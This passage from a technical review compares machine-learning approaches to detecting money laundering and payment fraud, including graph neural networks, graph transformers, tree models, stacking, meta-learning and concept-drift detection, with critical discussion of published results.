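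It also caught only 2% of the laundering payments that belonged to no pattern. These payments made up 38% of the laundering in that dataset and 71% in a similar dataset with less laundering, so missing them limits the F1 score however well a network recognises patterns.

Bilgi and Atasu (2024), in *MEGA*, object to numbering the links because, if the order is arbitrary, renumbering them can change a model's output even though the payments are the same. Egressy and colleagues order the links by date for this reason, which solves the problem as long as no two links have the same date.

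Bilgi and Atasu's network does not use the numbers. It first combines all the payments from each payer, then combines the results across payers. Suppose one account pays $400 three times and another pays $1,000 once. A network that combines all the payments in one step, by taking the largest, finds $1,000. Theirs can add up each payer's payments first and find that the biggest payer sent $1,200. Bilgi and Atasu prove that the two-step method can calculate everything the one-step method can, and more, when both use the same set of sums and averages.

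### Graph transformers, and the cost of a large graph

A plain GNN typically adds up or averages its messages, so it has no direct way to give more weight to the one that matters. A graph transformer calculates a weight, called attention, for each neighbour, so that messages with higher weights count more. It is named after the transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, which weighs words against one another in a similar way.

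Lin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *FraudGT*, adapt this idea to payments. Their network updates an account roughly as follows:

new h(v) = sum over neighbours u of (attention weight of u × gate × message from u)

FraudGT uses the details of the payment between the two accounts in two ways. They raise or lower the attention weight, so a suspicious payment can make a neighbour count for more. They also set the gate, which controls how much of each number in the message gets through. Without the gate, FraudGT's F1 score on a small AMLworld dataset fell from 0.70 to 0.02, because most of the useful information in these data belongs to the payments and not to the accounts. Adding the three changes from Egressy and colleagues raised the score to 0.76, compared with 0.69 for the best of the earlier GNNs. The next section discusses whether such leads remain in a fair comparison with simpler models.

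FraudGT is a transformer that compares each account only with its direct neighbours, because comparing every account with every other would be impractical on a bank's data. Two million accounts, the number in the larger AMLworld datasets, form about four trillion pairs.

A network can rarely process the whole graph at once. The largest AMLworld dataset has 180 million payments from 97 days, and one of the networks that Egressy and colleagues tried ran out of memory on 32 million. Researchers usually take a batch of payments and sample some of the accounts around them. Egressy and colleagues sampled 100 neighbours at each of two steps. Sampling keeps the computation manageable but may leave out some of the intermediaries in a laundering pattern.

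The amount of computation depends heavily on how large a sample the model needs. For each batch, a version of FraudGT with numbered links and marking needed about 18,000 accounts and 162,000 payments. The strongest earlier type of GNN needed 67,000 accounts and 729,000 payments to achieve its best score. Partly for this reason, FraudGT processed about 2.4 times as many payments per second.

Reverse messages also take a lot of computation. On a dataset of 5 million payments, the three changes together lengthened GIN's training from about half an hour to more than three and a half hours and cut the rate at which it scored payments from 53,000 to 18,700 per second on a single graphics processor. Reverse messages accounted for nearly all of the extra training time. At the slower rate, scoring 180 million payments would still take under three hours.

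Speed also matters less for laundering than for card fraud, because a bank has weeks to file a report. Tariq and Hassani therefore propose running their method in periodic batches to sort through the alerts that a bank's rules have already raised. They ran all their experiments on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. They report that the program from Blanuša and colleagues could not process the medium-sized AMLworld datasets on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

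Newer graph transformers also process each account's payments in order. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (Komarov, 2026) combines this with attention over the graph. On corporate payments with added fraud rings, the model detected 96.5% of the ring fraud, compared with 85.1% for the best competing model, and its false positive rate was about 29% lower.

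However, its precision of 96.3% would not carry over to a bank. About a fifth of the test cases were fraudulent, as calculated from that precision and the reported recall of 95.9% and accuracy of 98.4%. If only one case in a thousand were fraudulent, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 9%.

### Scoring payments, accounts or groups

All these networks can score an account from its final numbers, or a payment from its details and the final numbers for the payer and payee. Other methods divide the graph into communities of accounts and rank each community by risk, which leaves investigators to work out who did what.

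Whether a model should score payments, accounts or customers depends on how the bank will use the score. The bank needs a score for each payment if it wants to stop a transfer before the money leaves. But money laundering investigators usually examine an account or a customer, and use individual payments as evidence.

The choice also changes the base rate, so scores for payments and accounts are not comparable. In one version of AMLworld, 0.03% of payments count as laundering, but 1.14% of accounts sent or received at least one such payment. Some of those accounts may belong to people who did nothing wrong.

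A model that scores accounts often starts by averaging each account's payments, which can hide a suspicious one. Suppose an account makes 200 payments, of which one deserves a suspicion score of 0.9 and the others 0.01. The average is about 0.014, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 0.9.

Lim, Tae and colleagues (2027), in *TRACK*, build a model around this observation. It treats all of an account's payments in a given period as a group and learns from one label for the whole group, so nobody has to label individual payments. TRACK works in four steps:

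1. It describes each payment with up to 50 features, covering the payment itself and the earlier behaviour of both accounts.
2. A small neural network turns each description into a list of 64 or 128 numbers.
3. For each position in the list, TRACK keeps the highest number that any of the account's payments has there. Different payments can therefore contribute different clues.
4. A weighted sum of these highest numbers gives the account's score.

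The only information TRACK uses about an account's surroundings is the history of the account on the other side of each payment. It does not pass messages through the graph.

Lim and colleagues compared it with Multi-GIN and FraudGT, which learned from labels on individual payments and gave each account the score of its most suspicious payment. The table shows average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and, like the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1.

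| Dataset | TRACK | Multi-GIN | FraudGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld (simulated) | 0.467 | 0.326 | 0.432 |
| AMLNet (simulated) | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.915 |
| AMLSim (simulated) | 0.998 | 0.717 | 0.107 |
| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin) | 0.433 | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| HOFINET (payments between banks) | 0.672 | 0.558 | 0.543 |

TRACK beat both on four of the five datasets, although it had less detailed labels. Part of the lead may come from its features, since the other models did not receive the same account histories. But TRACK's average precision also fell from 0.467 to 0.137 on AMLworld and from 0.672 to 0.443 on HOFINET when Lim and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average and changed nothing else.

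Lim and colleagues tested whether taking the maximum penalises busy honest customers, since each extra payment is another chance of a mistakenly high score. They gradually added ordinary payments to the innocent accounts in the test data, and TRACK's false positive rate stayed low and did not climb steadily.

TRACK can also point investigators to particular payments. On HOFINET, the payment it ranked highest in a suspicious account was a flagged one 84% of the time, compared with 82% for Multi-GIN and 46% for a random choice.

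TRACK has only a small practical advantage on HOFINET, the only one of the five datasets that comes from real banks. If investigators could examine only 500 accounts, TRACK would find 15.0% of the suspicious ones, slightly fewer than the 16.1% for the best of the other models trained on account labels.

The labels also suit TRACK unusually well, because it looks for the most suspicious payment. Lim and colleagues had no decisions from real investigations, so they labelled an account as suspicious whenever at least one of its payments carried a flag. An investigator may instead report an account because of several payments that are unremarkable one by one, or because of something outside the payment data. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how TRACK would perform on such cases.

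## Do graph models catch more crime than simpler models?

Information about an account's neighbours usually helps a model find crime, but a simpler model with extra columns describing the neighbours may use it just as well as a graph neural network. On AMLworld's small simulated datasets, the two approaches perform about equally, with F1 scores of 0.76 for FraudGT, a graph model, and 0.79 for Tariq and Hassani's simpler model.

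Studies of real records are more informative because nobody planted the patterns in them. Three such studies cover Bitcoin transactions, money mules in India and customers of a Norwegian bank.

### Bitcoin transactions in 49 snapshots

The most widely used real dataset comes from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset and reported the first results on it. It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 links, which show money moving from one transaction to the next. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit because the sender belonged to a category such as scams, ransomware or Ponzi schemes. It labelled 42,019 as licit and left the other 77% unlabelled.

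The transactions come in 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. Each snapshot covers less than three hours, and no link joins one snapshot to another. A laundering scheme that takes several days therefore cannot appear as a connected chain.

Each transaction in the Elliptic dataset has 166 features. The first 94 describe the transaction itself, including its fee and number of inputs. The other 72 summarise the transactions directly before and after it, including their highest and lowest fees. Even a model that ignores the links between transactions therefore receives some information about a transaction's neighbours. Elliptic also assigned the labels partly by using rules of thumb about features such as the number of inputs, so some of a model's success may come from relearning those rules.

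Weber and colleagues trained their models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. Their best simple model was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer networks and ran the main models ten times each. The table gives F1 scores for illicit transactions.

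| Model | Weber and colleagues | Maganti |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| Random forest, without the neighbour features | 0.694 | – |
| XGBoost, all features | – | 0.775 |
| Ordinary neural network, all features | 0.653 | 0.549 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.481 | 0.53 |
| GCN, an early type of GNN | 0.628 | 0.503 |
| Best GNN tested | 0.720 (EvolveGCN) | 0.689 (GraphSAGE) |

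The random forest did better both times. Maganti presents this as overturning a consensus that graph networks do better on Elliptic, and gives the random forest's 2019 score as 0.64. The 2019 paper's table lists it as 0.788, and its abstract already reports that the random forest was superior.

The 2019 results show that the graph contains useful information. Adding the 72 neighbour features raised the random forest's score from 0.694 to 0.788. Adding the GCN's output instead raised it to 0.759, and adding both raised it to 0.796. On this dataset, a plain summary of the immediate neighbours provided nearly everything that the early network could extract from the links. There was little more to extract because each transaction has only 2.3 neighbours on average.

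### Leakage from the test period

Maganti also examined what happens when information from the test period leaks into training. In the clean runs, GraphSAGE received only the first 34 snapshots during training. In the exposed runs, it processed all 49 but still learned only from labels in the first 34. The F1 score fell from 0.689 in the clean runs to 0.294 in the exposed runs, although this kind of exposure usually makes a model look better than it is.

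Elliptic has no links between training and test transactions, as Maganti notes elsewhere in the paper. This conflicts with Maganti's explanation that misleading messages travelled along such links and caused the drop. Exposure to test transactions during training can still affect the network, because it rescales its numbers using the average and spread of all the transactions it is processing. It is unclear whether this could cause such a large drop.

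The direction of the effect also fits poorly with Maganti's broader argument that leakage explains the good scores of graph networks in earlier papers. One experiment does fit that argument. A random forest given GraphSAGE's output along with the usual features scored 0.807 when GraphSAGE had processed the test period during training, and 0.699 when it had not. But Weber and colleagues describe their training as inductive, which normally means that it leaves out the test period.

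The comparison between the random forest and the networks in the clean runs is more reliable. Maganti gave the networks an advantage by using their scores on the test period to decide when to stop training them, but the random forest still performed better.

### Did random links beat real ones?

Maganti claims that GraphSAGE did better when its links joined transactions at random than when they followed the flow of money. Maganti describes this as a result of clean training, but the figures seem inconsistent with that description.

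| GraphSAGE run | F1 | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage experiment: clean | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.928 |
| Leakage experiment: exposed to the test period | 0.294 | 0.182 | 0.846 |
| Link experiment: real links | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.847 |
| Link experiment: random links | 0.380 | 0.254 | 0.886 |
| Link experiment: no links | 0.316 | 0.196 | 0.876 |

The run with real links matches the exposed run almost exactly on all three measures and differs greatly from the clean run, so the link experiment almost certainly used the exposed setup. It shows that random links did less harm in a network that was already performing badly for another reason.

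In a cleaner experiment from the same paper, Maganti trained two versions of GraphSAGE without data from the test period, one with the real links and one with its links switched off, and gave the output of each to a random forest. The real links raised the forest's score slightly, from 0.649 to 0.684. Maganti reports no run with random links that also excluded the test period, so the claim that random links beat real ones remains unproven.

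### When the dark market closed

An online market for illegal goods suddenly shut down at snapshot 43, and every model began to fail. Illicit transactions made up 11.6% of the labelled training data and still made up 11.1% in snapshot 42. Their share fell to 1.8% in snapshot 43 and to 0.3% in snapshot 46, where three of 960 transactions were illicit. The F1 score of the GraphSAGE version that Maganti breaks down by snapshot fell from 0.346 in snapshot 42 to 0.016 in snapshot 43. This failure is hard to see in the overall scores because about three-quarters of the illicit test transactions came before the closure.

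The lower base rate probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. Maganti attributes the collapse to it, arguing that the models kept a threshold that suited a rate of 11.6%. A lower base rate would reduce precision, but it would not reduce recall if the remaining crimes looked like the earlier ones, because a fixed threshold would still catch the same share of them. GraphSAGE's recall fell from 36% to about 6%, and it was only 4% in the last snapshot, when illicit transactions were back at 11.8%.

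More likely, the crimes themselves had changed. Maganti objects that transaction features hardly drifted, but that measurement covers all transactions, nearly all of which were legitimate. Weber and colleagues retrained their random forest after every snapshot, using the correct labels, and it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions. It had few examples to learn from, since snapshots 43 to 47 contain only 64 illicit transactions in total.

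### Money mules in India

The strongest evidence for graph models comes from bank account data. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, owned by India's central bank, has published five years of retail banking records with about 400 million transactions. In *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) used these records to look for money mules. Of the 94,063 labelled accounts, investigators had confirmed 2,488 (2.6%) as mules.

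Their graph joins accounts to their transactions, customers, branches, addresses and postcodes, and to the parties they trade with. Two accounts that share an address are therefore two steps apart, even if neither has ever paid the other. The researchers tested two GNNs on this graph, their own HeteroGraphSAGE and an existing design called RelGNN.

For comparison, they trained three boosted-tree models on 58 features of each account, including totals and averages of its transactions. They hid all data from the day an account was flagged onward, so that the models couldn't use the results of an investigation to identify mules. For accounts that nobody flagged, they hid data from the day of the last transaction onward. The test set had 14,110 accounts, 373 of them mules.

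| Model | Mules found at the model's own threshold | Other accounts flagged | Mules in the top 100 alerts | Mules in the top 500 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroGraphSAGE | 337 | 68 | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 96 | 338 |
| XGBoost | 236 | 88 | 99 | 281 |
| LightGBM | 222 | 58 | 98 | 282 |
| CatBoost | 229 | 98 | 96 | 281 |

When each model raises 500 alerts, Ahmad and Deodhar's network finds 58 more mules than LightGBM, the tree model with the best F1 score. That is a large lead, but they emphasise a lead of 115, for which the network raised 405 alerts and LightGBM only 280. A team that can investigate only 100 accounts would do slightly better with XGBoost. The most obvious mules seem to be recognisable from their own transactions, while the graph helps with those that look more ordinary.

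The comparison favours the graph models, because the tree models received no features about an account's neighbours. On Elliptic, the random forest beat the networks because it had such features. Ahmad and Deodhar cite GADBench, an earlier comparison on ten datasets, in which tree models with simple neighbour summaries matched specialised graph models. Their study is therefore good evidence that information about an account's neighbours is useful, but not that using it requires a GNN.

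HeteroGraphSAGE's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.746 to 0.815 when the researchers let it sample more of each account's wider surroundings, while keeping the sample of the account's own transactions the same size. With the smaller sample of surroundings, it barely beat the best tree model, which scored 0.733.

The test is also weak evidence of how well the network would detect new kinds of mule. Ahmad and Deodhar divided the accounts at random instead of by date, so a model could be trained on mules flagged in 2025 and tested on mules flagged in 2021. Members of one criminal ring could also end up in both the training and the test data. A random division conceals the kind of change that made Elliptic's models fail after the dark market closed.

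Mules are also far more common in this dataset than suspicious customers are at some banks. *DELATOR* (2022) gives a ratio of about two reported clients to every 100,000 others at Inter, a digital bank in Brazil. If mules were that rare, HeteroGraphSAGE, with the same recall and false positive rate, would wrongly flag roughly 270 customers for each one it flagged correctly.

### Suspicious customers at DNB

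Johannessen and Jullum (2023), in *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, kept a real bank's base rate. They built a graph from a year of records at DNB, the Norwegian bank whose alerts Jullum had studied earlier. The graph contains about 1.7 million individual customers, 205,000 companies, and 3.2 million people and companies outside the bank. Some links are payments, and others show that a person owns, runs or sits on the board of a company.

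The model had to predict which individuals had become the subject of a money laundering case. There were 7,732 of them, or 0.45%, according to Johannessen (2026), *Bruk av grafbasert maskinlæring til deteksjon av hvitvasking*, a talk on the published version of the study. They include people whom investigators examined but decided not to report.

A payment from a company and a seat on its board give a bank different information, so the researchers used a separate message-passing network for each combination of sender and link. A small neural network then combined the results. Adding the results together instead lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.180 to 0.153.

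The simpler models were logistic regression and ordinary neural networks. Unlike the trees in the RBIH study, they received information from the graph, through 83 extra features that summarised each customer's position and neighbours.

| | Best simpler model | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.124 | 0.180 |
| Precision when finding 10% of suspicious customers | 35% | 51% |
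| Precision when finding 50% of suspicious customers | 6% | 10% |

To find half of the suspicious customers, investigators using the graph network would examine about ten people for each one they found, compared with 17 using the best simpler model. That is much less work, and the comparison is fairer than the Indian one because both models had information about neighbours. But the 2023 study did not include boosted trees, the usual benchmark. Johannessen's talk adds XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, to a chart of the results but does not give its figures.

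The network's design also matters a great deal. A version of GraphSAGE with one round of message passing scored 0.084, below the 0.108 that logistic regression scored with the extra features.

Johannessen and Jullum, too, divided customers at random. Each link from a payer to a payee records only the number and total value of payments over the whole year, so the model could use payments made after a case had begun. The study also has selective labels, and they suggest making use of this by re-examining customers who have a high score but no case against them.

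### Why one bank sees only part of the chain

More than 60% of the points in DNB's graph lie outside the bank. DNB knows about an outside account only through its payments to and from DNB's own customers. If a customer pays an account at another bank, and that account passes the money to a third bank, DNB has no record of the second payment, so its graph has no links between outside accounts. A better model cannot recover the missing links, and Johannessen and Jullum note that banks are often unwilling or forbidden to merge their customer records.

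Most tests on simulated data ignore this. A researcher who trains FraudGT on AMLworld gives it the payments of every bank in the simulated economy, of which there are more than 30,000 in one of the small datasets. Gige, Buschmann Alsbirk and Coscia (2026), in *Evaluating fraud detection algorithms in a decentralized scenario*, tested a more realistic arrangement with two steps:

1. Each bank trains a model on the payments that involve its own accounts, and sends the payments it flags to a government authority.
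2. The authority trains a second model on the flagged payments from all the banks, and decides which ones to investigate.

The experiment used only the six largest banks, since most of the simulated banks have too few payments to train a model. FraudGT's F1 score was 0.56 on one version of the data and 0.12 on another, down from 0.71 and 0.32 in the usual test.

When a simpler model replaced FraudGT in one of the two steps, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.49, both higher than FraudGT achieved with everybody's payments. The original drop therefore cannot be due only to banks working separately. The result also suggests that a bank and an authority should choose their models together, since the best model for one step alone may work badly when the two steps are combined.

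### Pooling what the banks know

Banks can cooperate without sharing their customers' payment records. In federated learning, each bank trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the model's adjusted weights, which a coordinator combines. A small bank can then learn from crimes it has never encountered. Gige and colleagues report that earlier studies of laundering had good results with this method, but point out that the authority still has to work through the payments the banks flag. Each bank also still applies the model only to its own part of the graph, so none of them can see a cycle that runs through three banks.

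To find the cycle, someone has to analyse several banks' payments together. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tried this in Project Aurora and finished the first phase in 2023. It simulated payments within and between countries and included laundering among them. It then compared how much laundering was detected when each bank monitored only its own payments, when banks in one country pooled theirs, and when banks in several countries did. It also tested techniques, such as encryption, that keep the data private during the analysis. The trade publication Fintech Nexus reports that the pooled arrangements detected between 60% and 75% of the laundering, far more than banks working alone.

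BIS's *Project Hertha* (2025), the successor to Aurora, reported a more modest result. The BIS and the Bank of England tested how much the operator of a payment system could help banks detect crime using as little data as possible. Such an operator handles payments between many banks, so it already has a view of the network. On simulated payments among 1.8 million accounts, the operator's analysis helped banks find 12% more criminal accounts than they would have found alone. For patterns of crime that were new to the models, the improvement was 26%.

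The full BIS report explains that the 12% increase in accounts uncovered was measured against a model of how banks perform when they monitor in isolation. Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud* instead describes it as participating banks uncovering 12% more accounts. If real banks are better or worse at monitoring alone than the modelled ones, the gain from pooling will be different.

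The Bank of England called system-wide analysis "just one piece of the puzzle" and said it would raise legal and practical questions that the project had not examined. It also stressed the importance of labelled training data. A payment operator does not investigate customers, so it would probably need to get those labels from banks, along with the mistakes and omissions in them.

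## How does meta-learning help when fraud is new and examples are few?

When fraudsters change their methods, a bank at first has only a few examples of the new fraud. The bank mentioned earlier, with 8 confirmed impersonations among 3,419 accounts, could hardly train boosted trees on them in the usual way. Researchers often propose meta-learning for this problem, but they use the word for two different techniques. The older one trains a model to combine the outputs of several other models, while the newer one trains a model to adapt quickly from few examples.

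The older technique saved money in tests on real card payments. The newer one has done well in experiments, but mostly on data unrelated to payments. Large models pre-trained on billions of payments are also a strong alternative to the newer technique.

### Combining models from several banks

In the late 1990s, Salvatore Stolfo, Philip Chan and their colleagues looked for a way to let banks learn from one another's fraud cases. Laws and commercial rivalry kept banks from sharing customer records, but a bank could share a trained model. *JAM* (Stolfo, Prodromidis and colleagues, 1997) describes software that trains models where the data are stored and then combines them.

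Chan, Fan and colleagues, in *Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (1999), tested this approach on 500,000 card payments from Chase Bank and 500,000 from First Union Bank. Fraud made up 20% of Chase's records and 15% of First Union's, far more than in ordinary traffic. With Chase's records, the method had four steps:

1. Split each month's honest payments into four groups, and add all of that month's frauds to each group. Every group is then half fraud.
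2. Train four types of model on each group. Eight months of payments gave 32 groups and therefore 128 models.
3. Run the 128 models on payments from a later month, and record their answers next to the correct labels.
4. Train one more model, the metaclassifier, on those answers, so that it learns how much weight to give each model.

This technique is also called stacking. The researchers tested the metaclassifier on payments from three months later still, because labels took about two months to arrive.

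They measured success by how much money each method saved, which the table shows. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and an investigation costs a fixed sum, so payments smaller than that sum are not worth investigating.

| Method | Savings at $50 per investigation | Savings at $100 per investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 128 models combined, balanced groups | $761,000 (51%) | $604,000 (41%) |
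| One decision tree, balanced data | $647,000 (44%) | $437,000 (30%) |
| 32 models combined, original mix | $575,000 (39%) | $471,000 (32%) |
| One model, original mix | $360,000 (24%) | $278,000 (19%) |
| Chase's existing commercial system | $461,000 (31%) | $389,000 (26%) |

Much of the gain came from balancing the training data. When an investigation cost $50, a single tree trained on balanced data saved more money than 32 combined models trained on the original mix. Chan and colleagues warn that the comparison with Chase's system may be unfair, since its developers had much more training data and may have been optimizing for a different measure.

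The advantage also depended on fraud being common. When the researchers removed frauds until only 1% of payments were fraudulent, their method no longer beat Chase's system. At 0.1%, neither saved anything, because the investigations cost too much for the fraud they prevented.

The researchers then let the two banks exchange models. Chase recorded two features that First Union did not, so it also supplied small models that estimated the missing values from the other features. Chase's best savings rose from $870,000 to $877,000 (about 1%) and First Union's from $944,000 to $963,000 (about 2%). Combining a bank's own models helped much more than adding models from the other bank.

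Stacking also needs many labelled cases to train the metaclassifier. It can let one bank use what another has learned about a type of fraud, but it does little when the type is new to all of them.

### Training a model to adapt

In the newer kind of meta-learning, a model practises learning from few examples. Its training consists of many small tasks, such as finding the fraud at one bank from ten known cases, then doing the same at another bank. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017. It has a two-level objective:

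adapted settings for task i = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on a few known cases from task i)

choose θ to minimise the sum, over all tasks, of the loss on new cases from task i under its adapted settings

θ stands for the model's starting settings, meaning all its adjustable numbers. The loss measures its errors. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the errors, and α sets the size of the step. The lower level adapts the model to each task in one small step. The upper level looks for the starting settings from which that one step works best.

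The starting settings that meta-learning finds often differ from those found by ordinary training. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and must work at two banks. Its loss is θ² at bank A and 3(θ − 4)² at bank B, so the ideal value is 0 at A and 4 at B. Ordinary training on both banks minimises the total loss, which gives θ = 3. With a step size of α = 1/6, a single training step from any starting value reaches the ideal value at B but covers only a third of the distance to the ideal value at A, so meta-learning starts at 0.

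| Starting value | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step at each bank |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary training) | 12 | 4 |
| 0 (meta-learning) | 48 | 0 |

The meta-learned starting value is four times worse until the model adapts, so a bank benefits only if it has at least a few reliable examples to adapt with.

### Comparing a payment with average cases

Another method adapts without changing the model's settings at all. A neural network gives each payment a position, and the average position of a few known cases becomes the prototype for their class. The model then compares each new payment with the prototypes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift*, give the formula, which for fraud and normal payments becomes:

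probability of fraud = e^(−distance to fraud) ÷ (e^(−distance to fraud) + e^(−distance to normal))

Suppose the known frauds have an average position of (3, 1) and normal payments an average of (0, 0). A new payment lands at (2, 1). Using squared distances:

- distance to fraud = (2 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 1
- distance to normal = (2 − 0)² + (1 − 0)² = 5
- probability of fraud = e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.98

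During training, the program repeatedly picks a few cases of each class to form the prototypes and a few more to test them. It adjusts the network until the test cases land near the right prototype. When a new kind of fraud appears, the bank can average the positions of the first five or ten cases to form a new prototype and start using it immediately.

But one average can misrepresent a varied class. If half the frauds lie around (3, 1) and half around (−3, 1), their average is (0, 1), which is close to the normal payments and far from every fraud. The bank would need a separate prototype for each kind. The method also relies on the network to separate normal payments from a kind of fraud that was not in its training data.

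### Few-shot detection on graphs

Few-shot learning means learning from a handful of labelled cases. *Few-shot Network Anomaly Detection via Cross-network Meta-learning* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies it to graphs. Its basic model, GDN, uses a graph neural network to summarise each point and its neighbours, and a second, small network to turn the summary into a score. Training pulls the scores of unlabelled points towards a reference value and pushes those of known anomalies at least five standard deviations above it. GDN therefore treats every unlabelled point as normal, much as banks treat customers nobody has investigated.

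The full version, Meta-GDN, learns from four similar networks before it turns to the one of interest. Each network has ten labelled anomalies.

1. For each of the four networks, Meta-GDN adapts a copy of GDN to a small batch of points, half of them known anomalies. The experiments used five gradient steps instead of one.
2. It tests each copy on a fresh batch from the same network.
3. It adjusts the shared starting settings to reduce the copies' total loss, and repeats the process 1,000 times.
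4. It fine-tunes the result on the network of interest, using the labelled anomalies there.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. The columns differ in how many labelled anomalies each model had in the network of interest.

| Network | GDN, 10 anomalies | Meta-GDN, 10 anomalies | Meta-GDN, 1 anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviewers | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| PubMed articles | 0.438 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
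| Reddit threads | 0.379 | 0.395 | 0.380 |

With a single labelled anomaly, Meta-GDN performed at least as well as GDN did with ten. But Meta-GDN also trained on 40 anomalies from the other networks that GDN did not use. Ding and colleagues did not test a GDN trained on those networks in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much the two-level objective contributed beyond the extra data.

*MetaGAD* makes a comparison of this kind. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGAD*, work with only one graph and ten labelled anomalies, and divide the work among three networks:

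1. An encoder first learns to describe each point without using any labels.
2. An adaptation network reshapes these descriptions to make anomalies easier to separate.
3. A detector gives each reshaped description a score.

The detector learns from the training cases, while the adaptation network learns from separate validation cases. Each update to the adaptation network aims to make the detector do better on the validation cases after the detector's next training step. This is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its few examples and fails on new ones. Xu and colleagues compared MetaGAD with a simpler version that pre-trained the encoder and then fine-tuned on the labelled anomalies. MetaGAD had the higher AUC, and the simpler version began to overfit after about 200 rounds of training.

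On reviews from Yelp, MetaGAD's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.316, compared with 0.272 for the best competing method. On Amazon reviews it was 0.410 compared with 0.362, and on Wikipedia-style edits the two were almost equal, at 0.043 and 0.042. MetaGAD did nearly as well on the Yelp data with one labelled anomaly (0.314) as with ten. This is surprising, but it may be because the validation cases, which also guide the training, are labelled too.

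None of the nine datasets in these two studies is financial. Besides Yelp, Reddit and PubMed, they cover scientific citations, Amazon products and reviews, and wiki pages. In five of them, the researchers planted the anomalies, partly by linking a random set of points to one another, which crudely resembles a fraud ring. The Yelp labels in Ding and colleagues' study come from Yelp's filter for fake reviews, so a model scores well by imitating the filter.

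### When the patterns change, and when only the base rate does

Concept drift is change over time in the patterns a model was trained to recognise, or in how common they are. In card payments, honest customers can cause it as well as criminals. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) gives customers' changing habits as its example.

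If only the base rate changes, frauds and honest payments each look the same as before, but there are more or fewer frauds. The model still ranks payments in the right order, and its probabilities need only a simple correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of fraud at the new base rate ÷ odds of fraud at the old base rate)

The prototype formula treats fraud and normal payments as equally common. For the payment at (2, 1), it gives odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of fraud, a probability of about 98%. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the odds of fraud before looking at the payment are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are then 55 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

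Few-shot adaptation cannot make this correction. From ten known frauds, a model can learn what the new frauds look like, but not how common they are, because somebody chose those examples for being frauds. Meta-GDN even trains on batches in which half the points are anomalies. To estimate the new base rate, the bank has to count frauds among all its payments, or among a random sample of them.

A change in the patterns is more serious, because the model then ranks payments in the wrong order, and adjusting the odds or the threshold will not fix that. Few-shot adaptation can correct the ranking by moving the fraud prototype or taking a few gradient steps on the new cases. A few-shot method might have helped when the dark market in the Elliptic data closed, but it would still have needed a correction for the lower base rate.

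Few-shot adaptation also needs somebody to find the first examples, which may never happen with a new method of money laundering.

### Detecting drift

A bank also has to notice when something has changed, and many drift detectors do this by monitoring a model's error rate. DDM, one of the oldest, raises an alarm when the change in that rate is too large to be chance. ADWIN compares an older period with a recent one and adjusts the length of both. Other detectors compare recent payments directly with earlier ones.

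Meta-ADD, the detector that Yu and colleagues built, also tries to identify the type of drift. It calculates how the error rate changes from one time window to the next. A neural network maps this series of changes to a point, and Meta-ADD chooses the nearest of four prototypes, which represent sudden, gradual, incremental and no drift. Yu and colleagues trained it on 5,000 simulated data streams. On new simulated streams, it identified each type correctly in 91% to 98.5% of cases.

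The researchers also tested Meta-ADD on records of electricity prices, weather, spam, airline delays and poker hands. Nobody knows when drift occurred in these records, so they compared detectors by measuring the accuracy of a simple model that used each one. The model using Meta-ADD was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best model using another detector. However, Meta-ADD could have a person label the drift whenever its prediction was uncertain. Without these labels, its lead was only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

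Payments are a harder case because fraud is so rare that a model could start missing all of it and its error rate would hardly change. A bank could monitor recall instead, but it would have to wait for the labels. A detector that compares payments directly needs no labels, but it will mostly respond to changes among honest customers, who make nearly all the payments.

### Frequent retraining and pre-trained models

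The simplest response to drift is to retrain the model regularly on recent cases, which also helps it adjust to changes among honest customers. With a collection of models like the one Chan and colleagues built, the bank can add a model trained on the latest month and drop one that is out of date. But retraining is slow to pick up a new kind of fraud because most labels arrive late, and a dozen new examples have little influence on a model that also learns from thousands of old frauds.

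Pre-training, like meta-learning, gives a model a good starting point, but it does not aim specifically at fast adaptation. A large neural network first learns how customers usually behave from payment histories without fraud labels, for example by predicting a customer's next payment or filling in details that the training program has hidden. The company then fine-tunes the network on its labelled frauds.

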